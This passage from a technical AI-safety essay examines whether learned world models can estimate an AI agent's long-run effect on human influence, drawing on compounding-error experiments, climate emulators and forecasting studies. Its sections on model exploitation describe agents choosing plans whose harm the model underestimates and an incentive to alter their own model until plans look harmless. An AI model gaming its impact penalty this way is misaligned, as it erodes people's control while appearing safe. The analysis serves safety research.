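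The model's errors in the two rollouts are also less likely to cancel when the agent does something new. The rollout in which the agent does nothing may closely resemble the training data, while the rollout with the new action enters situations the data doesn't cover, so the model makes different mistakes in each.

Even with a perfect model, the agent's estimates have some random error because they come from a limited number of rollouts. Suppose people have about a 50% chance of keeping some ability, and the agent's decision lowers that chance by one percentage point. If random events are independent in each rollout, the agent needs about 20,000 pairs of rollouts, one with the decision and one without, to estimate the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point. If both rollouts in a pair share the same random events, and the decision changes the outcome in only 1% of pairs,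 about 400 pairs are enough. Sharing random events reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes in the model.

### Experiments with learned models

Most experiments on compounding error date from 2015 to 2022 and used simulated robots or small grids. They tested much smaller models than those now in use, but they help explain when errors grow and what designers did about them.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, then repeatedly fed the predictions back in. They began with an artificial system in which they could choose how strongly each state carried over to the next. The error quickly settled at a constant level when the system was stable, so that disturbances faded, but grew so fast that they could no longer plot it when the system was unstable. We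 would expect this pattern from the sensitivity limit.

Other factors mattered less. More random noise made predictions worse but did not make the error compound faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on how fast the error grew, as long as the system stayed equally stable. Changing the type of neural network helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system matters more than the choice of model. If the same holds for societies, a better model would improve forecasts of human influence less when losses of influence reinforce one another than when people correct them.

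Lambert and colleagues note that the error usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for controlling the robot. On the artificial system, a trivial model that always predicted zero had errors comparable to those of the neural networks, because the state never moved far from zero. Such a model would assign zero impact to every action, so low prediction error is weak evidence that a model can estimate impact.

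The effects of actions were hard to predict. In the artificial system, Lambert and colleagues varied the effects of actions on the state between runs, so the model could not learn them. When they removed the effects, the error fell by a factor of about 100. A forecast of society's general course could leave out the effects of one agent's actions and still be fairly accurate, but an impact penalty depends on those effects.

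Designers mostly responded by predicting less far ahead. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with a model learned from limited data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its success depends on. A long horizon lets the agent choose among more elaborate plans, and when data is limited, some of those plans look good only because the model is wrong. The effect resembles overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve follows the noise in a small sample. With more data, the best planning horizon becomes longer.

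*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization, a widely used method built on short predictions. The agent collects real experience, and the model then generates many short rollouts, each starting from a state the agent visited. Errors therefore have only a few steps to build up before the next rollout starts again from a real state. On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

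Episodes for a simulated hopping robot lasted 1,000 steps, but the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and gradually lengthened them to only 15 steps. 200-step rollouts were accurate enough to use but produced worse behaviour than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. At the robot's usual rate of 125 steps per simulated second, 15 steps cover about an eighth of a second and 200 steps cover 1.6 seconds.

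Fixed-length rollouts are too short where the model is accurate and too long where it is inaccurate. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the length depend on the state. After each real step, their agent measures the model's prediction error. It learns to estimate the total error ahead from each state, much as it learns to estimate future reward, and gives less weight to rollout lengths with larger expected errors. They tested this in a four-room maze, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. An agent with fixed-length rollouts failed to learn, while the adaptive agent outperformed both it and an agent without a model. The method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly stops a rollout when it leaves the region where the model is accurate enough.

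These methods transfer poorly to impact penalties. An agent can learn a task from short rollouts because it also has a value function, which estimates the reward after the rollout ends and can be corrected from real experience. The agent has no comparable experience of how its decisions affect human influence five years later. Shortening a penalty's rollout in unfamiliar situations would remove late harms from the penalty where the agent knows least about what its actions might cause. A cautious designer would want the agent to do less in those situations, or to ask someone.

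### Current world models

Today's world models include systems that generate video, simulate traffic for self-driving cars and let robots rehearse their movements. They are much more capable than the small networks in the older experiments, but their errors still compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how slight mistakes in the position, speed or contact of objects build up until the simulated events are physically impossible.

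The roadmap lists several partial remedies. Models in the Dreamer family predict a compact internal summary of the scene instead of every pixel, so that irrelevant visual detail doesn't add to the error. Other designs estimate uncertainty by combining several models, plan at several timescales, or return to real observations at regular intervals. According to the roadmap, "none eliminates the problem". *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) describes another approach, which is to predict many steps ahead at once.

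Short rollouts remain common in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Janner and colleagues' method because learned models are often accurate only over short horizons, and its sample code uses five-step rollouts. It suggests that once the model is reliable enough, training can use roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one, but it still considers the real steps essential to limit the model's bias.

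How long a modern world model stays accurate depends on what it has to predict, so it is hard to give one number. A generated video of a street might look convincing long after it stops correctly predicting where each car will be. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites tests in which video models produced realistic pictures but broke physical laws, or showed robot movements that a real robot could not carry out. Visual realism would be even weaker evidence that a forecast of human influence is accurate, because most of that influence is not visible in a video.

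Training data is also a problem. Internet video shows how the world looks, but rarely records what someone did and what would have happened otherwise. The roadmap notes that data linking actions to outcomes is much scarcer. A model trained mostly on passive data may learn what usually follows a scene without learning what an action changes, which it needs to know to estimate impact.

Language models can also serve as simulators, for example by predicting how a group of customers or officials would react to a new policy. The model predicts each reaction from text that includes the earlier ones, so errors can build up in the same way. Researchers can test a language model on past events to avoid waiting years for results, but its training data may already include the outcomes.

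### When an agent optimizes against its model

An agent that plans with a model chooses plans by their predicted results, and this makes the model's errors worse. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to find one whose predicted result depends on a mistake. Researchers call this model exploitation. The agent doesn't have to know that the model is wrong or intend to deceive anyone.

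Prediction error can make an impact penalty too low even if the model's estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 plans that earn the same reward, and each would reduce people's influence by 10 points. The model's estimates of this loss have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest estimate will be about 5 points on average, and the agent will pick that plan. With 10,000 plans, the lowest estimate will be about 2.3 points on average, so the agent will receive less than a quarter of the appropriate penalty for a plan that is no safer than the others.

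When an agent uses the same model to predict both reward and impact, it favours plans for which the model predicts too much reward or too little impact. For instance, if the model doesn't represent people's gradual loss of negotiating skill, a plan in which the agent takes over all of a firm's negotiations receives no penalty for that loss. That plan may score higher than one that leaves the work with employees but has a smaller side effect that the model does represent.

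The agent can also discover errors in predicted reward sooner than errors in predicted impact. If a plan earns less reward than the model predicted, the agent finds out when it carries out the plan, and it can retrain the model on the result. Evidence that the plan reduced human influence more than predicted may take years to appear. Repeated training could therefore remove the errors in predicted reward but leave those in predicted impact, and the remaining errors would mostly lower the penalty.

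Agents don't always exploit their model's errors. Janner and colleagues compared the reward their agents earned in the model with the reward they earned in the real environment, which in these experiments was a physics simulator. The two matched closely for the hopping robot, and across all the tasks the model tended to predict too little reward. They attribute the good match to short rollouts, which give a policy fewer chances to benefit from the model's mistakes. Their method also collected new data from the environment throughout training. An impact estimate over five years would have neither short rollouts nor this regular supply of new data.

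A change in the agent's behaviour can make the model less accurate, because the model learned from situations that the old behaviour produced. Janner and colleagues derive a cautious upper bound in which the one-step error rises by twice the total variation distance between the old policy and the new one. If the error must stay below 0.0000027 to detect a 1% shift after five years, this bound would allow the new policy to differ in only about one decision in 730,000, even if the model had been perfect for the old policy. They consider the bound too pessimistic. When they measured the error directly, it rose as the policy changed, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

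More data of the same kind may not be enough to predict harm. The Shanghai roadmap describes driving simulators that learned only from safe, expert drivers and then failed to predict what happens when someone drives dangerously. An impact model trained on data from well-behaved agents could have the same weakness. It would be least reliable for the actions the penalty is supposed to prevent, and an agent that searched widely for low-penalty plans would be likely to find some that include those actions.

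A common defence is to train several models on different samples of the data and distrust predictions on which they disagree. An impact penalty could use the highest of their estimates. The agent would then gain nothing from a mistake that only one model makes, but it could still exploit a mistake that all of them share, such as a slow social effect that is missing from all the data. The models would also often disagree about long-run effects. If their estimates for every new plan ranged from 0 to 4 points of lost influence, the agent would receive a penalty for 4 points almost whatever it did, which would do little to steer it away from harmful plans.

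## Predicting aggregates over years in climate and in society

Most experiments on compounding error tested predictions like where a walking robot's legs will be a moment from now. An impact penalty might need an easier kind of prediction. For example, it could depend on what share of a town's decisions people will still make in the 2030s, even if nobody can predict who will rule on a particular planning application in March 2031. Similarly, climate scientists can't forecast the weather in Paris on 14 July 2050, but they can estimate how warm an average July there will be around then.

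### Trajectories and statistics

A trajectory is the exact sequence of states a system goes through. A statistic summarizes many states, for example as an average or as the frequency of some event. In a chaotic system, trajectories soon become unpredictable, but statistics can remain easy to predict.

A simple example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it at each step with 4x(1 − x). If two runs start at 0.3 and 0.300001, the gap between them roughly doubles with each step, and after about 20 steps the runs no longer resemble each other. Yet the average over a long run is 0.5 from almost any starting point. Someone who knows the starting point only roughly can therefore predict the average, but not the value at step 50.

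The average depends on the rule, so if the 4 becomes 3.2, x settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and its average rises to 0.66. Similarly, a brighter sun would change the atmosphere's averages, whereas an extra gust of wind changes only its trajectory. An AI agent that moves a council meeting by a day changes the course of events, but one that helps abolish the council's right to review decisions could change how much influence people have for decades. A penalty based on averages would mostly ignore the rescheduling but would penalize the agent for helping to abolish the right.

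### Learned models of the atmosphere

Climate emulators, learned models that imitate the atmosphere, show that this can work far beyond the range of a weather forecast. Researchers usually train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, which combines the standard equations for air flow with a neural network for clouds, rain and other processes too small for the model's grid. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator trained to predict the next 12 hours of global weather in two six-hour steps. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues released its successor, ACE2.5, in November 2026 (*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*). ACE2.5 takes daily steps and includes random variation,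 so repeated runs produce a range of possible weather.

| Model | How far ahead training looked | Longest runs | Accuracy of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, 2023 | Up to 3 days | 40 years (22 of 37 runs finished) | Smaller temperature bias than 22 physics-based models |
| ACE2, 2024 | 12 hours | 1,000 years | Explains 93% of the variation in yearly global temperature since 1940 |
| ACE2.5, 2026 | 1 to 3 days | 1,000 years | Within 0.05°C of global warming from 1940 to 2020 |

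To simulate 1,000 years, ACE2 takes about 1.46 million steps, each starting from the previous prediction. The total water in its atmosphere did not drift over that time. In ACE2.5, any drift was below 0.2% per thousand years.

Part of the explanation is that ACE2 conserves the mass of dry air and moisture exactly. A correction after each step restores the right totals, so the model can't gradually lose air or create water. An earlier version of ACE without these corrections showed unrealistic changes in the strength of the seasons over 100-year runs, although it also differed from ACE2 in other ways.

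Not every emulator is this stable. A finer-grained version of NeuralGCM completed 35 of 37 two-year runs, but 15 of the 37 forty-year runs broke down, and the temperature results cover only those that finished. Climate runs that break down are easy to recognize and discard, but a simulated society could go wrong and still look plausible.

### Good weather forecasts and good climates

None of these models can predict the weather on a given day years ahead. Kochkov and colleagues found that the best single forecasts track actual weather patterns for one to three days, but then errors grow quickly because nearby trajectories diverge. Beyond about a week, the average of many runs has a considerably lower error than any single forecast.

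ACE2.5 forecasts weather less accurately than its predecessor, ACE2, in some respects. Five days ahead, its error in a standard measure of air pressure is 17% higher, even after averaging nine runs. But its average rainfall over ten years is 13% more accurate. McGibbon and colleagues also found that longer training, which improves the weather forecasts, made the simulated climate over several decades less accurate in some copies of the model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) also concludes, from a wider range of models, that lower short-range error does not guarantee a more accurate climate.

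A designer therefore couldn't choose a model of society by how well it predicts next week. Climate researchers address this problem by comparing long runs with the record. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four copies of ACE2 in the same way on output from a physics-based model. One copy followed the long-term record much less closely than the others, and 80 years of data made this easy to see. We have no comparable record for human influence.

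The same caution applies to a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. In ACE2.5's forecasts, the spread between runs matches the actual error to within 4% from the third day on. But from year to year the spread is too small, and the observed global temperature often falls outside it. An impact model whose error bars are reliable for next week could likewise have misleading ones for the next decade.

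### The right average with the wrong causes

In the long runs, researchers also supply the sea surface temperature at every step, and the ocean has a large effect on how warm the air is from year to year. The emulators estimate how the air responds to those temperatures. A similar model of society might take the share of work that AI does each year as an input and estimate how human influence responds, but someone would still have to forecast that share.

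Christensen (2026), in *ACE2-NEMO*, removed some of this help by connecting ACE2 to a physics-based ocean model, so that the air and ocean could affect each other. The combined model ran for several decades, but its variability and response to carbon dioxide were unusual. Christensen traces this to problems in how ACE2 handles sunlight and feedback from the atmosphere.

An impact penalty requires predicting what happens when one cause changes and the rest stay the same, and the emulators do this poorly. Watt-Meyer and colleagues fixed carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while letting the ocean warm as it did historically. The air near the surface should still have warmed, because the ocean did. According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), physics-based models reproduce the historical warming in this kind of test even with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level. ACE2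 lost much of the warming, and in ACE2.5 the warming trend from 1980 to 2019 fell to roughly half the observed one.

McGibbon and colleagues conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut. Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together in the training data, so a model could predict the warming well without separating their effects. Similarly, AI use, the size of the largest firms and the time people spend online might all rise together for twenty years. A model trained on those years could forecast the overall loss of influence accurately but be badly wrong about how much one agent's decision adds to it.

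Researchers have some ways to reduce the problem. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* describes hiding some of the inputs during training, which forces the model to predict each variable from the others. This improved results on climate data unlike the training data. Watt-Meyer and colleagues suggest adding simulations in which only carbon dioxide or only the ocean changes. A physics-based model could produce these simulations, but nobody has a trustworthy equivalent for a society.

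The emulators also become less reliable under conditions missing from the training data. When Kochkov and colleagues warmed the ocean by 1 or 2°C, NeuralGCM reproduced some well-established features of a warmer climate. At 4°C its response no longer matched what climate scientists expect, and the runs with warmer oceans drifted.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models over 1979 to 2024. Most were trained on data ending in 2014. The AI models typically had smaller average errors than the physics-based model in the comparison. But most underestimated the warming trend to some degree, errors tended to be larger after 2014, and predictions diverged when the ocean was 2 or 4°C warmer. One model, cBottle, generates each snapshot of the weather from the ocean temperature and other inputs without feeding its earlier output back in, so its errors don't compound.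 It was still among the models that captured less of the recent warming.

Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because it rose so steadily that a model could infer the date from it and memorize when events such as a strong El Niño happened. A model of society could do the same with almost anything that grows every year, including the use of AI.

### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

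Some of the earliest work on impact penalties tried to replace trajectories with statistics. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by one vote. If we compared this history with the one in which the voter got biscuits, we would attribute the election result to the AI, although any number of small events could have tipped it.

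Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities. If Alice had a 50% chance of winning regardless of what the voter ate for breakfast, the breakfast had no predictable impact, and the AI receives no penalty for it. An AI that manipulated thousands of voters and raised Alice's chance to 90% would receive a penalty.

They also propose coarse graining, which means describing the world by a long list of broad variables and ignoring everything else. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list would need millions or billions of entries, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

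$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Here X means that the AI was turned on, ¬X means that it was not, and $V_w$ is one possible combination of values for all the variables. To give ¬X a real probability, the signal that turns on the AI would pass through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so that the signal has a tiny chance of failing.

This formula is better suited to detecting a sudden takeover than a gradual loss. Suppose the list has 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes" without the AI. If the AI forces all of them to "yes", R is almost 1. If it raises the chance of each "yes" to 60%, every combination remains very unlikely and R is only about 0.0000002. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any event rather than for any single combination, is about 0.42. Armstrong and Levinstein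 mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and a penalty for gradual losses would need one.

Under another of their proposals, an AI has low impact if someone who examined the world, perhaps 50 years later, could not tell whether it had ever been turned on. The penalty would depend on how much data the examiner would need to find out. The long horizon would cover slow effects, but the AI would have to estimate what a much better reasoner could infer from the state of the world in 50 years.

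Armstrong and Levinstein also recognize that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch and have no proof that it resolves every problem. Indifference could keep AIs from dividing a harmful plan among themselves, but it is less clear how it would help when thousands of firms each automate a few decisions for their own reasons.

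All of this work is conceptual, without experiments. Six years later, Lindner and colleagues pointed out that coarse variables don't remove chaos, because they include the weather, which a small disturbance can eventually change. A more capable AI might also switch to a more detailed description of the world if that helped it predict. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probability of each future state under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, after averaging over all outside disturbances. To their knowledge, nobody had turned this into a working penalty by 2021.

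In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) called the need to rely on an imperfect model the "world model problem". An agent should count only the impact it can predict, so the penalty changes whenever its model changes. As the agent learns more, what it counts as impact may no longer match what people mean by the word. It might also have an incentive to alter its model until its plans appear harmless. Naiff and Goel found little research on either problem for impact penalties, and proposed starting with toy worlds where the agent has partial observations and a flawed model.

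They also give a formula for coarse graining, with an example penalty equal to the expected distance between the variables in the actual world and in the baseline. This penalty has the same problem with the election. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning in both worlds and the results are independent, the two worlds will have different winners half the time, so the expected distance is 0.5 even though the AI changed nothing predictable. A penalty has to measure the distance between the probabilities in the two worlds.

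Climate emulators make this kind of comparison practical, at least for the atmosphere. ACE2.5 simulates about 4,400 years per day on a single graphics processor, so a researcher could run 1,000 years with some change and 1,000 years without it in about 11 hours. Knowing whether the model responds correctly to the change is harder, as the test with carbon dioxide shows.

### How well people and models forecast society

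Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts over decades in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

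Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. A border with a 0.5% chance of changing each year has an 88% chance of staying the same for 25 years, so someone who always predicts no change will usually be right. That success is little evidence that anyone can predict the changes themselves, or how a particular decision affects their probability.

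Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested predictions about individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

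For grades and material hardship, the best entries had about 20% less squared error than predicting the average for everyone, which makes a typical error about 11% smaller. For the other four outcomes, they had about 5% less squared error. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

These results are closer to a failed forecast of one day's weather than to a failed climate forecast. Someone who can't predict one child's grades may still predict a city's average grades. But some penalties would need predictions about individuals. An assistant that manages one person's correspondence would have to estimate what that person will lose, and an average over thousands of users could hide the few who lose nearly everything.

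Several groups have examined how the accuracy of language models' forecasts depends on the time until the answer is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), forecasts tended to improve as the event approached. Some language models did better than prediction markets well before the event, but the markets were more accurate shortly before it because they reflected news faster.

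*TimeSeek* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten models that could search the web. Soon after a market opened, four of them forecast better than the market price, with Brier scores up to 17% lower. Just before it closed, all four had scores more than 70% higher than the market's. These comparisons are with the market, whose early prices may come from only a few traders, so they don't show that language models are better at distant forecasts than at near ones.

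*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids leaked answers by asking about the future of a simulated world. Language models read a report on the world's present state and then forecast later events. They answered questions about the report almost perfectly, but their forecasts had larger errors the further ahead the event was. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares 28 models on this kind of test. More capable models generally made better forecasts on the nearest questions (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and performance) but tended to do worse on the most distant ones (−0.42, with an uncertainty range that extends almost to zero). If that pattern holds outside the simulation, better general models will not automatically produce better long-range impact estimates.

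Results for stock prices are less consistent. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a specially trained model scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, while GLM-5.3, a general model, scored 48.9 and 57.4.

None of this is direct evidence about forecasts over decades. Capable language models are only a few years old, so nobody can yet have scored a ten-year forecast that one of them made in advance. Average scores can also obscure how well a forecaster predicts the most important events, which could include a rare one such as a permanent loss of human influence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the base rates gets an average Brier score of 0.149, and predicting all the rare events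 perfectly improves it only to 0.125.

### How society differs from the atmosphere

The effect of one storm on the next disappears into the general variability within weeks, so the long-term average does not depend on where a simulation starts. In a society, the effects of one event can last for generations. If people permanently lose the right to overrule an AI system, every later year is different, and averaging over many years will not remove the effect of that loss. A forecaster could still estimate the probability of such a loss across many simulated futures, but that requires good estimates of rare transitions, which are the hardest to learn from data.

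There are also few comparable histories. McGibbon and colleagues trained ACE2.5 on more than 25,000 daily states of a global atmosphere that obeys the same physical laws every day. Yearly records for 200 countries over 50 years would give 10,000 observations, but neighbouring countries and successive years resemble each other. None of those records would include an economy that runs largely without human labour. Predicting human influence in such an economy is closer to the test with an ocean 4°C warmer than to a repeat of the past 80 years.

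No one knows of a conserved total for influence, either. A modeller can require income shares to add up to 100%, and such rules might keep a simulated economy from drifting into implausible results. But people can keep their share of income while losing the power to decide how others provide that income. If a simulation slowly created or destroyed influence by mistake, modellers would have no rule like the conservation of moisture to correct the error.

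Unlike storms, people react to forecasts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that current policies will reduce people's influence by 40 points, but the government changes course and the loss is only 10. The forecast then appears wrong by 30 points. If developers retrain the model on that outcome without recording the effect of the warning, it will learn to predict smaller losses in similar situations, and the next government may receive no warning.

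AI systems also change the process the model is supposed to predict. A forecast based on how firms used the AI of 2026 could be out of date once cheaper or more capable systems arrive. An impact model that many agents consult also affects the outcomes it predicts. If it underestimates the harm of one method of automating purchasing, thousands of agents may choose that method at once, and an error that would matter little in one firm could affect the whole economy.

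### When a rough estimate is enough

One reason for optimism is that many social variables, such as laws, borders, skills and land ownership, usually change little from year to year. This makes both the near future and the effects of a decision easier to predict. Even without predicting the whole economy, we can see that if an agent's action reduces the number of people who can check its work, and few new people train for the job, most of that reduction will probably remain five years later.

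A penalty also doesn't need an exact estimate of the influence lost. If an agent's estimate for each of two plans may be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, the agent will still rank the plans correctly whenever the true losses differ by more than a factor of four. Many practical choices may be this clear, such as whether to keep a human reviewer or remove the role.

Some errors don't affect how an agent ranks its plans. In the example with three sectors, an agent that doesn't know whether people correct their losses could misjudge a decision's effect after 20 years by a factor of about 55. But if both of its plans reduce influence evenly across the three sectors, it misjudges both by the same factor and still ranks them correctly.

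The unknown factor matters when the agent weighs the loss against its task. At five years, the penalties with and without correction differ by a factor of less than three, so a cautious designer could use the higher one. At 20 years, the higher penalty might stop nearly all useful work, while the lower one might not stop the agent from doing anything.

The direction of an effect can also be uncertain. A universal income, for example, makes households both richer and more dependent on the government, and its net effect on people's influence depends on how strongly each change affects the other sectors. A model trained only on years in which incomes and political power rose together could predict a gain in influence when the result would be a loss, and the penalty would then steer the agent towards the more harmful plan.

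## Estimating long-run effects without simulating every step

Several methods could estimate how much influence people will have in five years without chaining 1,825 daily predictions. A model can learn to predict a later state directly. An agent can start from outcomes people might want and work backward to check how many are still reachable. Economists often predict a policy's long-term results from its early ones, without simulating anything. These methods avoid some of the error that builds up over a chain of predictions, but they need data or a model that may not exist for human influence.

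### One prediction for a whole sequence of actions

When a world model runs step by step, it starts most of its predictions from states that it generated itself, some of which could never occur. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* avoids this by training a separate function for each horizon. The function for horizon h takes the real starting state and a list of h actions, and outputs the state after the last action:

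$$\hat{s}_{1+h} = \hat{T}_h(s_1, a_1, \dots, a_h)$$

A ten-step rollout uses ten functions, each starting from the real state $s_1$. If the agent's actions depend on what it sees, it still needs the intermediate predictions to choose them. An inaction rollout doesn't need them for this purpose, because the agent does nothing at every step.

The paper compares limits on the error in the total reward over H steps. For a one-step model, the limit is

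$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,(C_1 + C_2)$$

and for the multi-step model it is

$$(H-1)\,C_1 + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,C_2$$

$C_1$ covers the training error and most of the error from limited data. $C_2$, which is typically smaller, covers the extra difficulty of learning from longer lists of actions. Over 1,825 days, the multi-step model reduces the multiplier on $C_1$ from about 1.66 million to 1,824 but leaves the multiplier on $C_2$ at about 1.66 million. $C_2$ shrinks with more data, so the multi-step model mostly replaces compounding error with a need for more data. The proof assumes a deterministic world.

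In tests on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, the multi-step model did at least as well as the one-step model and was more accurate at longer horizons. The longest horizon tested was eight steps. When the agent also used the model to choose its actions in the landing task, the model helped most in the middle of training. Earlier, the model was too poor to help, and later the agent's value function was good enough without it. There is no such value function for estimating impact over five years.

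A function that predicts five years ahead also needs examples that last five years. Fifty years of records from one country contain only ten separate five-year periods, and 200 countries provide 2,000, many of them similar. An agent that made just one yes-or-no decision a day could follow more than 10⁵⁴⁹ different sequences of decisions over five years. The function would have to generalize from a few thousand examples to sequences that nobody has tried. An impact penalty based on inaction rollouts needs only two of these sequences, one in which the agent acts once and then stays idle and one in which it stays idle throughout, but few organizations have let an AI agent act once and then left it idle for five years.

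### One prediction for a random future date

Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, introduced a model that doesn't need a fixed horizon. Their γ-model generates a possible future state at a random distance from the present. After each step there is a chance of 1−γ that this is the state to return, and a chance of γ that the process continues for another step. The average distance is therefore 1/(1−γ) steps, the same as the effective horizon. Later papers call it a geometric horizon model, because the distance follows a geometric distribution, and they call the distribution of states it learns the successor measure:

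$$m(X \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(S_{k+1} \in X \mid s, a, \pi)$$

Here X is any set of states, such as those in which people can still overrule purchasing software, and π is the policy the agent follows after its first action. A designer can estimate the total discounted reward by averaging the reward over many generated states and dividing by 1−γ. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) points out that this works for any reward function. A designer could therefore train one model and try several measures of influence on its output, as long as the states contain the relevant information.

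The choice of γ matters as much here as it does for attainable utility. One of the agent's decisions might end people's ability to overrule the software five years later. With daily steps, about 48% of the generated states would then come from after the loss if γ = 0.9996, but only about one in 1,500 if γ = 0.996. The generated states also aren't labeled with when they occur, so a high γ mixes losses in five years with losses in twenty.

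The model makes such a prediction in a single pass, whereas a one-step model needs n passes to look n steps ahead, as *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) explains. But the model still uses its own predictions during training. It learns from the equation

$$m(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[m(\cdot \mid s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

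where P gives the probabilities of the next state s′. For each real transition in the data, the training target is the actual next state with probability 1−γ. Otherwise, it is a state that the model itself generates, starting from that next state. At γ = 0.9996, only one target in 2,500 is real. The rest come from the model, so it can learn from its own mistakes. If the targets update once per pass through the data, information moves back one day per pass, and a loss five years away needs about 1,800 passes to affect today's prediction.

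Janner and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off between errors that compound during training and those that compound during use. At γ = 0, the model is an ordinary one-step model, and all the compounding happens in use. At γ = 0.9996, nearly all of it happens in training. With an intermediate value such as γ = 0.99, each jump covers 100 days on average, so about 18 jumps in a row would cover five years.

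A γ-model also doesn't get more information from the same data than a one-step model does. If the states are few enough to list in a table, training produces exactly the distribution we would get by counting the transitions in the data and running those one-step frequencies forward. So the limits on a one-step model's error still apply. A γ-model has an advantage in larger worlds because its inputs in training are always real states, and neural networks make additional mistakes when given blurred or impossible ones.

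Recent work has focused on making this kind of training more stable. *Temporal Difference Flows* uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a realistic state along a smooth path. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) reports that a suitable choice of path controls the bias from self-generated targets and makes long-horizon predictions more accurate. The flow-matching experiments succeeded in simulated control tasks, where data is easy to generate and the physics doesn't change.

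A designer could avoid self-generated targets by using later states from the records. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes this option but notes that real datasets stop after a limited time and come from several different policies. At γ = 0.9996, if we start from a random day in a ten-year record, about 53% of the target dates fall after the record ends. Leaving out those targets would bias the model towards the near future, where a slow loss has barely begun.

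A major advantage of self-generated targets over complete five-year records is that they let the model join short pieces of data. It could learn from one country how people lose a skill and from another what happens once the skill is gone, even though neither record covers the whole process. This works only if the description of each state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the data records whether officials may overrule the software but not how recently any of them did so, the model would treat an office full of practised officials like one where nobody remembers how to do it, and predict the same future for both. The model also needs data from the late stages of the process, because no amount of data on offices that still work well would show what happens after their staff have lost control.

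### Counting what people can still attain

A designer who has a world model still has to decide what to measure in the states the model predicts. Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve, which may differ from what people could achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes measuring people's power directly and making it the agent's objective. A person has more power in this sense if they could reach more of the goals they might conceivably have, so the agent doesn't need to know which goals they actually have.

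They revised the method in August 2026. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start with a person's capability C to attain a goal g, where a goal is simply a set of states that the person might want:

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

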